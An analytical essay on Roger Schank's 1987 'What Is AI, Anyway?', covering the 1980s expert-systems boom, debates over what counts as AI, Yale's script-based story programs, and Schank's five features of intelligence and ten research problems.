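# Roger Schank's 1987 essay "What Is AI, Anyway?"

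## The essay and the field it addressed

"What Is AI, Anyway?" is a seven-page essay by Roger Schank (1946–2023), an American computer scientist who spent most of the 1970s and 1980s at Yale University writing programs meant to understand stories. Schank asks what separates a program that belongs to artificial intelligence (AI) from other software. He answers with a list of features he expects of anything intelligent and a list of research problems. The essay begins on page 59 of the Winter 1987 issue (Vol. 8, No. 4) of *AI Magazine*, the quarterly of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Derek Partridge and Yorick Wilks reprinted it in their 1990 collection *The Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*.

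Schank wrote "What Is AI, Anyway?" to introduce a set of Yale's technical reports, which is why the essay's examples come from Yale. The publisher, Scientific DataLink, sold the reports of AI laboratories on microfiche. In the magazine, the essay is followed directly by a history of the Yale project by its assistant director, Stephen Slade. Much of the rest of the issue is about programs for industry. One article describes a program that designs elevators, another reports commercial trends at that year's AAAI conference, and a third assesses the software tools then sold for building "knowledge-based systems". Schank doubted that putting knowledge into a program was enough to make the program AI.

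Schank worked in business as well as academia when the essay was published. The contributors' page in AAAI's issue lists him as a professor of computer science and psychology, director of the Yale Artificial Intelligence Project, and founder and chairman of Cognitive Systems, Inc., a New Haven company.

### From sentences to memory

Schank's research started with language, where the basic difficulty is that wording is a poor guide to meaning. *Ten Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Schank and Owens, 1987), a Yale report from early in the same year that covers much of the essay's ground, illustrates this with the verb "took". "John took an aspirin", "John took a bus to New York" and "John took Mary to the party" look alike but describe quite different events. Different wordings can also describe the same event, as in "John took a bus to New York" and "John went to New York by bus", and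 a program that stores the English words will miss the match.

Conceptual Dependency, which Schank published in 1972, was an early attempt at a notation for the underlying meaning of sentences. It builds every action out of about a dozen basic ones. The bus trip becomes a PTRANS, the basic action of moving something from one place to another, with John as both mover and thing moved, New York as the destination and the bus as the instrument. Taking the aspirin becomes an INGEST. The notation suits simple physical acts but quickly becomes unwieldy beyond them. Schank and Owens estimated that "John bet Sam fifty dollars that the Mets would win the World Series" needs about two pages.

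A story leaves most things out, and readers fill them in from knowing how such occasions usually go. Scripts gave programs this kind of knowledge. A script is a stored sequence of the events to expect in a familiar situation. In the standard example, a restaurant visit, a customer enters, sits down, orders, eats, pays, leaves a tip and goes. When a man with a notepad turns up at the table, a program with this script can match him to the ordering step and use the inferences stored with it, rather than reason from scratch about who he is. Two Yale programs of the late 1970s, SAM and FRUMP, used scripts in this way.

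The weak point of scripts was choosing the right one. Schank and Owens describe a man who needs change for a phone call and walks into a diner. A program that picks its script by location will predict that he will order a meal.

From about 1979 Schank turned to memory and to how a program might reorganise what it knows. He and his students broke scripts up into smaller, more general structures, linked in a hierarchy, which they called Memory Organization Packets. By 1987 the group was working on explanation patterns, which are stored causal explanations that a program can adapt to a new and surprising event. They believed that people learn largely by explaining to themselves why something did not go as expected. This work accounts for much of Schank's impatience in the essay with programs that stay as they were written.

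### Expert systems and the boom

An expert system is a program that gives advice in one field by applying rules taken from human specialists. Building one begins with knowledge engineering, in which someone interviews the specialists and writes down what they know as rules of the form "if this is so, then conclude that". A second component, the inference engine, takes the facts of a case, finds rules whose conditions fit, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats until it has an answer. For example, a rule for assembling computers might add a cabinet if the order contains more circuit boards than the cabinet has slots. The design is commercially attractive because the engine contains nothing specific to computers, so a firm can make a new product by replacing the rules with ones about drilling or paint.

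The best-known success was R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University developed for the Digital Equipment Corporation to configure customers' orders. Funding from governments and corporations followed. The US Defense Department's research agency, known as ARPA and later DARPA, started a Strategic Computing programme whose goals included self-driving vehicles, and the Japanese government was funding its "Fifth Generation" computer project. Schank named Schlumberger, Xerox, Hewlett-Packard, Texas Instruments, GTE and Exxon among the corporations investing in AI. Academics, including Schank, also founded their own companies.

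The fullest record of how researchers felt about all this is *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the magazine's transcript of a panel at AAAI's 1984 conference in Austin, Texas. Schank spent his time on the panel recounting conversations, including one with a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies. The developer thought it terrific that a computer could now hold everything a person knows. When Schank replied that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer said, "No, but that's what expert systems are."

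Another was with someone from ARPA who complained of having more money for scientific research than there were scientists to spend it on. A third was about Schank's own new company, which made educational software. He had told a colleague that the programs drew on ideas from AI but had no AI in them, and the colleague answered: "Oh, sort of like expert systems, huh?" (Education later became his main business. By the time of Schank (1991), in *Where's the AI?*, he was at a new institute at Northwestern University that concentrated on teaching software.)

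### What the panel feared

Drew McDermott, a Yale colleague of Schank's, opened by describing a worst case in which, within five years, the self-driving vehicles, the Fifth Generation project and every start-up fail, the big companies lose interest, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects to avoid any association with AI. Some people were already calling this the "AI Winter". McDermott thought it unlikely, but he wanted the field to discipline itself to prevent it.

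Schank cared what corporations believed about AI, not what the press or the public believed, because corporate presidents talk to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense. There were far too few trained researchers to fill all the new corporate AI groups, so companies were staffing them with people who had read a book on the subject. He predicted that these groups would produce less than their employers expected, that the employers would say so in Washington, and that research would lose funding over failures that had little to do with it.

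Schank also feared that AI companies, even if they prospered, would draw people away from the unsolved problems, and that students would come to think a doctorate meant building another expert system. He said expectations were in that sense too low, because the field had forgotten that it was there to do science and was "nowhere near the solution". He admitted that he had once said he could do it all in ten years and had not. Eugene Charniak, another language researcher, had told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much.

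B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University thought the trouble lay in the field's ideas. Researchers had weak theories of knowledge and even weaker theories of how to use it, yet people looked at existing systems and concluded that they just needed more of the same, such as 30,000 rules or 50,000 frames (stored outlines of typical objects or situations). He also described how people had come to equate AI with expert systems, expert systems with rules, and rules with LISP, the programming language they were written in, until anyone who wrote LISP could believe they were doing AI. He expected an "AI dusk" at worst, and somewhat welcomed it. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, was more concerned with the public's fears of surveillance and lost jobs, which he thought were as strong as its hopes and had some basis.

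Two speakers, John McDermott and Ron Ohlander of DARPA, were calmer. McDermott doubted that disappointed customers walk away. He thought that people who get a useful program, even one less useful than they had hoped, learn what the technology can do and carry on. Ohlander made a similar point from his experience in naval procurement. Practically every computing project he had seen there ran into trouble, but the government kept buying because enough of them worked.

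The argument is reasonable, but it depends on successes, and the evidence for them was thin. When a listener asked which expert systems were in successful use, John McDermott was confident only about R1 and a few others at Digital. He had heard that users of other systems were pleased, but he did not know what those systems saved. Another listener told him that companies with book-trained staff did expect a great deal. Someone from a Fortune 50 company with a four-person AI group said the group was trying to drop the term "AI" and to say "knowledge systems" instead of "expert systems". The renaming that Drew McDermott had included in his worst case had therefore started while the money was still coming in.

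### Two answers from 1983

The worry about funding rested on an older question about what the funders were paying for. Schank had tried to answer it a year before the panel. *The Current State Of AI* gives two replies to the question "What is AI all about?" The scientific answer is that AI is a new tool for the ancient study of the mind. It aims to find out how people think, and an explanation counts only if it describes a process that could, in principle, run on a computer. The technological answer is that AI tries to get computers to do things that are fantastic by present standards, usually things only humans have done before.

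Schank saw that the technological answer, which defines AI as getting machines to do what only people could do until now, excludes AI's own successes. Once a program can do one of these things, the ability is no longer uniquely human, so the program no longer counts as AI. In *The Nature of AI*, a reply published in the same magazine, Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh disagreed with much of Schank's article but agreed that this test leaves AI with a shifting definition.

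People once considered chess the model of intelligence. By 1987, as Schank and Owens remark, a machine that played a good game cost a few hundred dollars, and nobody would call it intelligent in any general sense. They argue that researchers had never been clear about what they wanted from a chess program, and they reject the idea that a problem stops being AI once someone solves it. If the goal was good play, engineers had reached it, so anyone still dissatisfied must have wanted something else, perhaps a player that remembers its games and works out why it lost.

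In 1983, Schank's reason for not settling for the scientific answer was partly money. He argued that a field offering only theories of the mind would get as much support as psychology, philosophy and linguistics, which he described as "hardly at all". AI was much better funded because its sponsors believed in the technological answer, and they would eventually ask for something they could use. He thought the whole future of the field depended on whether the AI companies succeeded.

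Schank and Owens also raise an intellectual difficulty. Defining AI as the copying of the human mind would exclude a lot of good work by people who want intelligent behaviour but have no interest in how humans produce it. Schank wanted a description of AI software that would hold "under all circumstances", regardless of who had already built what. In 1983, his proposed criterion was that the program must learn.

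### The order of the essay

The 1987 essay returns to the question of what AI is and spends longer on the wrong answers. Its first paragraphs appear in the online record of the 1990 reprint, which Cambridge University Press lists under the editor's name as Partridge (2010), *What is AI anyway?* Schank begins by saying that publicity has left outsiders with almost no correct idea of AI, and adds that its practitioners are somewhat confused too.

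Schank then considers whether AI belongs to a neighbouring subject. He writes that many researchers think AI is mathematics because they are sure, before they have worked out what the questions are, that some logical formalism must be the best way to express what people know. Many practitioners, he adds, act as if AI were software engineering, on the principle that a program with knowledge in it must be an AI program. He traces that belief to industrial work on expert systems and blames it for much of the confusion about what AI should be studying.

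The *Introduction* to the same volume (Partridge, 2010) is the best short guide to the rest. Schank characterises AI by a list of features he considers critical, rather than defining it, and calls it, potentially, "the algorithmic study of processes in every field" of enquiry. That phrase comes almost word for word from the 1983 article, where he imagined a program that could generate the folk tales of any culture from one universal base. He said there that such a program would be AI, but that anthropologists would be the people to appreciate it.

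Schank then separates science from applications, more sharply than he had before. In 1983 he still counted a useful program as AI technology if it drew on earlier scientific work in AI, and at the panel he accepted companies selling "derivatives" as long as nobody confused them with real AI. In the essay he writes that science and applications are separate routes and that "the two routes have nothing to do with each other". He closes with ten problem areas that he does not expect anyone to solve in the foreseeable future.

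## Is a program AI because it contains expert knowledge?

Schank objects to the belief that knowledge is enough to make a program AI. He traces this belief to the expert-systems industry.

Expert knowledge alone does not make a program AI, because nearly every program that people use for work needs knowledge of that work to be useful. A payroll program contains tax rates, overtime rules and the dates of public holidays, which somebody who understands payroll had to explain to the programmer. Software for booking flights or controlling stock also contains specialist knowledge. If containing such knowledge were enough, nearly all useful software would be AI, and the term would no longer distinguish expert systems from anything else.

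Someone selling expert systems could reply that this argument uses "knowledge" too loosely. The payroll program's knowledge is mixed into its instructions, while an expert system keeps its rules separate from the inference engine that applies them, so a specialist can read the rules and add new ones without changing the rest of the program. The difference is real, but the seller is now claiming that an expert system is AI because of how it stores and uses its knowledge. By that standard, a program could contain a great deal of knowledge and still not be AI.

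### Form and content

Researchers who thought of AI as a kind of mathematics already held something like this view. They wanted programs to express knowledge in established logics, and feared that the field would otherwise be "unprincipled and ad hoc". Nilsson (1982), of the Californian research institute SRI, had defended a similar position in *Artificial Intelligence*. He thought AI was mainly about languages for stating knowledge as propositions and techniques for manipulating those propositions. He compared it to applied mathematics because its techniques serve many subjects, and he thought researchers should usually care more about the form of these languages than about what people say in them. On this view, geologists contribute the geology in a program that looks for minerals, and AI contributes the language and the methods of reasoning.

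Nilsson and Schank therefore agree that adding geology to a program does not make it AI, but they disagree about which part of the work is hard. In 1983 Schank gave the example of a computerised travel agent that knows everything about resort hotels. He thought that writing a fast search algorithm for it would be far easier than working out what it should search for, given a particular customer. That depends on which facts about hotels and holidaymakers the program represents, and a well-behaved notation does not supply them. Nilsson made an exception for commonsense knowledge of the everyday world, which belongs to no other discipline, and expected AI to deal with its content as well as its form. This exception is a large concession to Schank, whose story programs depended on that kind of knowledge.

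Schank was just as critical of work that only added content. He recalled that when he was a graduate student in linguistics, people could earn a doctorate by applying Transformational Grammar, then the latest theory of syntax, to one more language. Many foreign students used their native language. He saw AI going the same way, with people writing programs to analyse French or German sentences, or expert systems for making paint. He called this "applied AI" and said it was neither good science nor serious technology.

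### The inference engine

By 1991 Schank was showing educational software to audiences who kept asking him where the AI was. He decided that the question always rested on at least one of four assumptions about what AI means: magic bullets, inference engines, getting a machine to do something you did not think a machine could do (the "gee whiz" view), or having a machine learn. He held the last view himself.

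Schank suspected that the idea that a program's inference engine is its AI came out of business meetings. Researchers at Stanford and SRI had built programs such as MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections, and PROSPECTOR, which assessed sites for minerals. Business people probably asked where the AI was in these programs. Schank thought it lay in the researchers' ability to find out what the experts knew and represent it in a reasonable way. That answer would not have impressed a venture capitalist, so the inference engine was called the AI instead. Schank presents this history as a guess, and he was not a neutral observer, since he had spoken against the expert-systems boom for years.

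Investors also liked the inference engine because they wanted a company that could make one product and sell it 100,000 times. Expert systems were custom software, since building one for one problem did little to help a team solve the next. So the companies sold "shells", which combined an inference engine with tools for writing rules and left the customer to provide the knowledge. The sales pitch assumed that any programmer with the right tool could build an expert system.

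According to Schank, customers could build very little of any complexity with the shells they bought. If the AI had been in the engine, all of them would have had it. The engines were fairly simple software that checked whether the rules led to any conclusions, and the hard part was knowing what to program. Some companies trained their customers as knowledge engineers in a few weeks. Schank thought this was hopeless, because he had spent years teaching AI to graduates of the best universities and some of them still didn't understand it.

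Schank held that the AI lies in organising and representing knowledge, which means choosing what matters in a field and how a program should store it. Asking a specialist for rules is not enough, because an interviewer who writes down only the rules misses the expert's contradictory opinions, exceptions and feel for a problem.

Schank gives no count of failed shell projects, but his explanation of why they would fail is persuasive and shows where the difficulty was. He then assumes, without really arguing for it, that the AI must be wherever the difficulty is. But a hospital's billing system can also be very difficult to design without being AI.

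### Magic bullets and "gee whiz"

Believers in the magic-bullet view agree with Schank that intelligence needs a lot of knowledge and that getting it into a machine is hard. But they hope that if the machine is efficient enough at connecting things to each other, nobody will have to represent anything explicitly, and intelligence will come "for free". In another version, somebody discovers the missing ingredient in a garage. Schank attributed the view to strangers who wrote him letters, many venture capitalists and "possibly some connectionists", researchers who train networks of simple units instead of writing rules.

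Large language models are strong evidence against this dismissal. Their developers train a network to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, and nobody writes a restaurant script or a dictionary entry for "took". The models still answer questions about stories, translate and write working programs, over a far wider range of subjects than any program from Yale. Schank was right that intelligence would need a great deal of knowledge, since the training text holds more than any team of knowledge engineers could write down, and training also takes a lot of computing. He was wrong to treat the hope of avoiding explicit representation as a fantasy. The networks may well form representations during training, but the people he was mocking only said that programmers would not have to supply them.

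On the "gee whiz" view, a task stops being AI once a machine can do it. Schank had already rejected this moving definition in 1983, and in 1991 he tried to explain why the definition moves, using chess programs and machines that read printed characters as examples. First, people get used to what a computer can do. Second, they confuse a machine that does something intelligent with a model of human intelligence, and are disappointed when they look inside. Third, programmers spend most of their time turning a prototype into something unbreakable, which feels to them like software engineering and not AI, even when it is AI.

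Schank says that most people no longer counted either kind of program as AI, but AI Magazine still covered both. The issue that carried his 1987 essay also had an article on finding the address on a piece of mail and a report headed "HITECH Wins Chess Tourney".

### Scaling up

Schank's own answer in 1991 was that the AI is "in the size". He meant scaling up a method that works on a few examples so that it works on very many, or on a wider class of tasks. He believed AI researchers had privately used this test through the 1960s and 1970s without anyone writing it down.

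Schank gives an example from 1974, when he arrived at Yale. A junior colleague who was supposed to be in AI had written a program that successfully identified which number from one to ten someone had spoken. Schank asked how it worked and learned that it compared the incoming sound with a stored prototype of each number and picked the best match. This is a good method for recognising only ten numbers. But an AI researcher wants to know how a machine could recognise any word, which would mean comparing each sound with hundreds of thousands of prototypes if it used this method. The colleague had not thought about that, and Schank concluded that the program was not AI and that its author was not in AI either.

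Schank wanted a program that recognised the basic sounds of speech with the help of predictions about what the speaker was likely to mean. By 1991 he admitted that one could now conceive of a machine that stored every English word and compared them one by one. He avoids the question of whether that machine would be AI, and settles for saying that an AI program rests on a theory or an algorithm that is likely to scale up. The word "likely" is a weak point in this definition, because cheaper memory could turn a method that was unlikely to scale into one that scales well. The same ten-number program would then have a better claim to be AI than it had in 1974, even though its code had not changed.

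SHRDLU is a more awkward comparison. Terry Winograd's program of the early 1970s carried out English instructions about toy blocks, and by Schank's count it worked on 31 examples. A programmer could imitate that in a day by matching 31 strings of text with 31 responses. People regarded SHRDLU as AI because they believed Winograd had done it the right way and that it would handle many more sentences. Schank told people at the time that it would never work on a substantially larger number of sentences or in a different domain. He did not deny that it was AI. He says it had AI ideas in it, but in his opinion they were the wrong ones.

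Schank expected neither program to scale up, yet he called only one of them AI, so the scaling test cannot be what separated them. He seems to have counted Winograd's program as AI because Winograd was trying to solve the general problem and the speech researcher was not. That distinction depends on the researchers' aims as much as on their programs.

Schank uses chess to extend the test to a second kind of scaling, from one task to the larger class it belongs to. He asks whether a chess program's method explains anything about how people play, or would help with problems more general than chess. Early researchers had hoped it would. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, from the same period, was an attempt to find methods that would work on every kind of problem. Schank thought that work showed that people solve specific problems using specific knowledge. Brute-force chess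 programs revealed nothing about such knowledge, so he concluded that brute-force chess "didn't scale up at all".

This is too harsh. Schank describes the chess programs as searching a table of stored moves, but apart from openings and some endings, they worked out possible moves and replies during play and scored the resulting positions. The same procedure can play draughts or Othello if someone supplies the rules and a way of scoring. That generality is modest and far from general intelligence, but Schank never says how general a method must be to count as AI.

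### From FRUMP to ATRANS

Schank had tried scaling up himself. SAM, the script-based program his students built in 1976, could summarise, translate and answer questions about newspaper stories, but it was slow and handled only a few stories. FRUMP, which followed in 1978, was much faster, largely because it drew fewer inferences and extracted only the gist. It covered roughly fifty domains and succeeded on about 75% of the stories in them.

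The branch of the Defense Department that had paid for FRUMP then wanted to use it. Yale had to hire people to add knowledge of the relevant domains to the program, but after a year it was only slightly more robust. The sponsor was annoyed, and Schank was uneasy about spending research money on people who were not doing research. He also did not want to build products at the time.

By 1982 Schank had changed his mind, and he founded Cognitive Systems with FRUMP as the intended product. The company ended up building ATRANS, which reads messages banks send each other about international money transfers. Schank describes it as a FRUMP for one very narrow domain. It took about thirty man-years, on top of all the work on SAM and FRUMP, and much of that went on details such as the abbreviations of bank names. The company's programmers, who had come to do AI, also asked where the AI was. But the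 program worked, and several international banks were using it in 1991. The Coast Guard had a version, and people at a Defense Department meeting about three years earlier had identified it as one of only three AI programs in use for defence.

These are Schank's own figures, and ATRANS was his own company's product, but he had little reason to inflate the thirty man-years, since aQuantity of labor that large would not impress a customer. The figure supports his warning that a program that handles five examples is probably less than a tenth of the size of one that handles fifty, because the complications multiply. The history fits less well with the idea that the AI is in the size, since ATRANS became useful by covering one domain, while nobody could use FRUMP, which covered fifty. At thirty man-years each, fifty domains would take 1,500 man-years, unless each system reduced the work needed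 for the next. Schank hoped for that, and he concluded that the people who sold shells had been right to build tools and had only "put the wrong stuff in the shell", which they should have filled with knowledge about various domains.

### Software engineering in 1987 and 1991

In 1987 Schank complained that practitioners mistook AI for software engineering. Four years later he wrote that "AI entails massive software engineering" and that it is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. The two statements are compatible, because a working AI program can need a huge amount of ordinary engineering even if the engineering isn't what makes it AI.

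But his view of what engineering does for the science changed. In the 1987 essay, science and applications have nothing to do with each other. In 1991, he says that scaling up will force researchers to face real problems of AI, and that some practicality may help the field reach "the next level of theory". In the abstract of the published article (under Schank), he adds that large programs will make designers deal with the peculiarities of their users and will serve as templates for later work.

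His advice to students changed just as much. In 1983 he wrote that nobody should get a doctorate for building yet another piece of technology. In 1991 he complained that the field produced researchers instead of builders, and was in danger of raising a generation of "computationally sophisticated philosophers". His reason was practical, that sponsors had spent too much money to accept programs that worked on five examples. His own situation had changed too, since he now ran an institute whose sponsors expected working software. His experience with ATRANS is still the better argument for the later view, because he learned something from it about the size of the problem that he had not learned from any prototype.

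### Are "AI ideas" a criterion or a circle?

Since a program can fail to scale up and still count as AI, Schank falls back on saying that an AI program is one with AI ideas in it. This definition is circular on its own, but he gives it some content by saying that AI is about the representation of knowledge, so even a small program qualifies if it deals with representation "in some coherent fashion". This improves on the belief he attacks, because a program can contain a lot of knowledge without anyone having thought about how to organise it.

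This criterion is still too broad. People who design databases think carefully and coherently about how to represent customers, orders and payments, and a good payroll system depends on their work. Schank's own example of a program full of AI ideas raises the opposite problem, because it may not qualify. ASK TOM, from his institute, stored video of an expert talking and labelled the clips so that users could find the right one. The program did not fully represent what the expert was saying, and Schank readily says that such systems "do not know what they know". If ASK TOM qualifies, the AI idea must be in the labelling, but a good librarian's cataloguing could then qualify too.

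Schank's 1983 criterion was that a useful program must draw on earlier AI science to count as AI. By this criterion, ATRANS qualifies because it descends from SAM and FRUMP, and a finished product could remain AI after it stops amazing people. But applying the criterion requires an independent way to decide what AI science is and which early programs belonged to it.

Schank also says that AI people never ask where the AI is, and that it shouldn't matter to the outsiders who do. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and denies that the term refers to a coherent set of technologies. She is interested in how people have used the idea, including to allocate resources. Schank's story of the inference engine is a small example of that, if he has it right, since sellers gave a component that name because investors wanted to see one. But people can misuse a term that has a good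 meaning, and Schank thought "AI" had one. To avoid circularity, he needed to describe intelligence without mentioning AI, and his list of features is meant to do that.

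## Five features of intelligence and ten problems for programs

Schank's five features of intelligence are communication, internal knowledge, world knowledge, intentionality and creativity. Coyne's *Designing Information Technology in the Postmodern Age* (1995) lists them from the 1990 reprint of the essay. Schank and Owens had discussed the same five, in the same order, in their Yale report earlier in 1987. None of the features refers to computers or AI, so the list at least avoids defining AI by the field's own ideas.

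People can communicate with an intelligent being, at least to some extent. Nobody can discuss anything with a rock or a tree, and dogs and cats fall somewhere in between. But not speaking the local language doesn't make a traveller less intelligent, and Schank and Owens add that some people whom everyone considers intelligent are impossible to talk to.

Internal knowledge is knowledge about oneself, including knowledge of what one knows. A person who has it won't start on a problem if the solution depends on a fact he knows he lacks and can't reasonably get. Dogs are hard to judge because nobody can find out what a dog knows about its own state of mind. Schank and Owens could suggest only two tests, asking questions and watching behaviour, and a dog can't answer questions. In a passage of the essay that Coyne quotes, Schank writes that intelligent entities should also know when they need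 something.

World knowledge means being aware of the outside world, being able to find information about it, and using old experiences to make sense of new ones. Yale's own story programs contained a good deal of information about subjects such as restaurants, but if they were given the same story repeatedly, they processed it each time as if it were new.

Schank uses "intentionality" to mean having goals and plans, though in philosophy the word usually refers to the way thoughts are about things. Schank and Owens credit even an oak tree with a few goals. They judge intelligence by how well a being can fit its plans to a situation it has not met before, not by how many plans it has, because a computer could store as many as anyone liked.

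Creativity has the widest range of the five features. An animal shows the lowest level when it finds a new way to its food after something blocks the old one. A person who uses a plan from one part of life to reach a goal in another shows a middle level. Newtonian mechanics and the invention of linear perspective are examples of the highest. The lowest level is hard to distinguish from ordinary competence, since a program that plans delivery routes can also find a way around a closed road.

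Schank and Owens are inconsistent about whether a being needs all five features to be intelligent. In their abstract, they write that every intelligent human, animal or machine "must, to some degree, exhibit" them, but in the body of the report they allow that a being could lack any one and still be intelligent. Only the second claim fits their own examples, such as the intelligent person who can't be talked to. Schank's essay also seems closer to the second claim. According to Partridge, Schank offers the list in the absence of a definition, though he considers the features critical.

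If a being can lack any one of the features and still be intelligent, none of them is necessary for intelligence. But Schank and Owens give no rule for a being that lacks two or three, and most of the features come in degrees. The list can explain why people hesitate to call a dog or a chess machine intelligent, but it can't determine whether either one is.

### From the features to the problems

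Schank and Owens turn the features into a research programme by asking what problems the field would have to solve before programs could have them. Their ten problems are representation, decoding, inference, control of combinatorial explosion, indexing, prediction and recovery, dynamic modification, generalization, curiosity and creativity. Partridge also counts ten problem areas in the essay but does not name them. The number is not special, since *Nine Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Schank and Owens, 1986) had listed nine the year before.

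The five features and ten problems correspond loosely. Decoding covers the understanding side of communication, but none of the ten problems is about how a program should decide what to say. No problem corresponds directly to internal knowledge, although curiosity comes close. Most of the ten concern what a program needs to understand a story, which Schank's group had been working on for over a decade.

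### John's bus

The first four problems all come up in the sentence "John took a bus to New York". Conventional computers manipulate symbols and pointers, and neural networks manipulate the strengths of connections, so a program needs a consistent way to represent the bus trip in one of these forms. This is the problem of representation. Schank and Owens want a scheme that neither hides important similarities nor creates false ones. For example, Conceptual Dependency represents taking a bus as a PTRANS and taking an aspirin as an INGEST, so the two representations don't share the verb "take".

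Schank leaves open whether a program should have one general representation of an event or a different one for each mental process that uses it. For example, a program with a single representation has to record John's bus trip before it is clear how the record will be used. Someone may later ask how long John was away, what he spent, or whether he could have met Mary on the way.

Decoding is getting from the input to the representation. Vision poses the same problem as language, since eyes supply patterns of light and shadow rather than doorways and cliffs. To decode "took", the Yale programs attached a small procedure to the word. The procedure builds a structure for travel if the object is a means of transport, for ingestion if it is a medicine, and for a date if it is a person and the sentence also mentions a social occasion. Storing a list of phrases such as "take a car" and "take a plane"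 instead would waste memory and would fail on "John took a hovercraft across the Channel", which people understand even if they have never met the phrase.

These procedures depend on facts about the world, such as that an aspirin is not a vehicle. Schank and Owens give two more examples: at the end of the day, a policeman took the bus home, and a bus driver took the bus back to the garage. Both objects are buses, so the procedure for "took" would treat the sentences alike. A reader knows from their jobs that the policeman is a passenger and the bus driver is driving. This is a good argument against treating language as a separate module to be finished first and connected to the rest later.

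Inference begins once the program has its representation. It is certain that John went to New York, and possible that he is still there, wanted to go, can't afford a car, is the bus driver, or is a hijacker. A program can draw such conclusions by chaining rules together, much as an expert system does. For example, Schank and Owens conclude that John is poor from the rules that poor people don't own cars and that people who don't own cars travel by bus.

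They admit that the conclusion may be wrong. The rules lead from poverty to taking the bus, but the program reasons backward from the bus to poverty, and plenty of people with cars take the bus to New York. Readers make such guesses all the time and are often right, so a program can't restrict itself to what strictly follows from the sentence. It needs some other way to decide which guesses are worth making.

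The number of inferences can become unmanageable, a problem called combinatorial explosion. Schank and Owens suppose that a program can draw five inferences from a fact and five more from each of those, so that step *n* adds 5ⁿ new inferences. The sixth step adds 15,625, bringing the total to 19,530, all from one sentence about a bus. Conceptual Dependency reduced the number by describing the world coarsely, which left less to draw inferences from, but this only delayed the problem.

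Scripts were a better remedy because the program only has to compare each event with a few expected steps. This greatly reduces the work, as long as the program has the right script.

In the diner story, John goes in only to get change for a phone call, so a program that relies on the script would wrongly predict a meal. To do better, the program has to start from the phone call and infer that John needs coins and that a diner has a till. The script contains none of this, so the program has to go back to chaining inferences.

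Larry Birnbaum, a colleague, suggested a harder story. An undercover agent follows a suspect into a hardware store. When the suspect begins to look at him nervously, the agent, who is standing next to a display of ropes, measures off some rope, pays for it and leaves. He bought it only to look inconspicuous. No reasonable number of inferences from ropes or hardware stores would lead to that explanation, and stored knowledge about undercover agents is unlikely to include anything about rope. Schank and Owens say they don't know how a program could make the connection without searching everything it knows.

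### Steaks and haircuts

Scripts therefore replace much of the problem of inference with one of retrieval. Building an explanation from scratch is slow, but looking one up saves work only if the program can find the right one quickly. Schank and Owens call this problem indexing, which means labelling items in memory so that the program can find the relevant one.

Their example is a conversation between two friends. One complained that he could never get his steak as rare as he wanted, which reminded the other of a time, years earlier, when he could never get his hair cut as short as he wanted. Steaks and haircuts have almost nothing in common on the surface, so Schank and Owens conclude that the listener must have noticed a general pattern in the steak story, something like people not believing you when you ask for an extreme, and used it to find the haircut in memory.

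The story makes it clear that surface features are not enough, but it is weaker evidence about how memory is organised. The listener might have labelled the haircut with that pattern years ago, as the theory requires, or he might have stored it without the label and noticed the likeness only when he heard about the steak. An anecdote can't distinguish these possibilities, and people usually don't notice when they fail to be reminded of something. Programs face the same difficulty either way. Telephones and restaurants are easy to index by, but Schank and Owens had no good account of how a program would recognise revenge, a double-cross or a love triangle.

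Once a program has retrieved a structure, it can use it to predict what comes next. It then only has to check each event against a few expectations, rather than work out from nothing what is going on. A prediction can fail because the program picked the wrong structure, because something bizarre happened, or because the expected event occurred in a form that the program didn't recognise. People recover from such failures. For example, a customer who expects a hostess but finds a counter decides that he is in a fast-food restaurant and changes his expectations.

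Programmers of the time often handled failure by backtracking, in which the program returns to its last choice and tries the next option. Schank and Owens call this "a non-theory" of recovery. There are too many options to try, and a robot that has walked off a cliff can't go back and choose another path. They wanted programs to anticipate failures and to use past failures to avoid new ones. CHEF, a Yale program that planned Szechwan recipes, attempted this.

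### The death of Swale

The remaining problems concern how a program's knowledge changes and grows. Schank and Owens explain most of them with the story of Swale, a very successful three-year-old racehorse who died suddenly. The newspapers couldn't immediately explain his death, so the Yale group asked people to make up explanations.

Some people suggested that Swale's owners had killed him for the insurance, but he turned out to be under-insured. Others suspected the owner of a rival horse, but investigators found no evidence of foul play. Jim Fixx, who wrote books about jogging, died of a heart attack, and his death suggested that Swale too might have had a hidden heart defect that exertion brought out.

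Schank and Owens point out that nobody seems to have reached these explanations by chaining small rules together. People were reminded of a familiar kind of death, which Schank and Owens call an explanation pattern, and tried it on the horse. These patterns are useful partly because they come with something to check, such as the size of the insurance policy. If the explanation holds up, the program can revise the structure that predicted a healthy horse, which is dynamic modification. The program must still settle where in memory to put the new knowledge and how widely to apply it. The lesson of Swale's death might apply to that one horse, to racehorses, or to all athletes.

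Generalization is learning from regularities instead of surprises. IPP, a Yale program that read news stories, looked for features that several stories shared and added the pattern to its expectations. Schank and Owens saw two faults in this method. It needs many examples where a person might need one or two, and it picks up coincidences, so IPP could form a false rule about the death toll of bombings in a particular country. They preferred that the program first explain an event and then generalize only over the features the explanation showed to be causes. With Swale, that would mean keeping the exertion and ignoring the colour of his coat.

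This is sensible, but the generalisation may be wrong if the explanation is wrong. If Swale did not die of a heart defect, a program that generalised from Jim Fixx would have learned something false about racehorses from a single case. A program that waited for more cases would have been slower and perhaps safer.

Schank and Owens count a system as curious if it makes an effort to find gaps in its knowledge and fill them. They read a class of graduate students a newspaper story about a teenage suicide car bomber captured before he reached his target. After each sentence, they asked what the students wanted to know. As Schank and Owens's theory of prediction would suggest, the students asked questions aimed at confirming or refining a partial idea of what the story was about. Schank and Owens concede that graduate students in a science are more explicit about hypotheses than most people. The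 students had also been told to ask questions, so the exercise shows more about what interested them than about why people are curious.

Schank and Owens return to Swale to illustrate creativity. Somebody joked that he had died of excitement at the thought of his future life on the stud farm, and they break the joke into steps. It starts from the folklore that too much sex leads to an early death. That can't apply to Swale, because racehorses usually aren't bred until they retire, but thinking of racehorses and sex together brings stud farms to mind. A future event can't kill a horse, but anticipating one might, just as share prices move on news of things that haven't happened yet. Anticipation causes excitement, and excitement can cause a heart attack.

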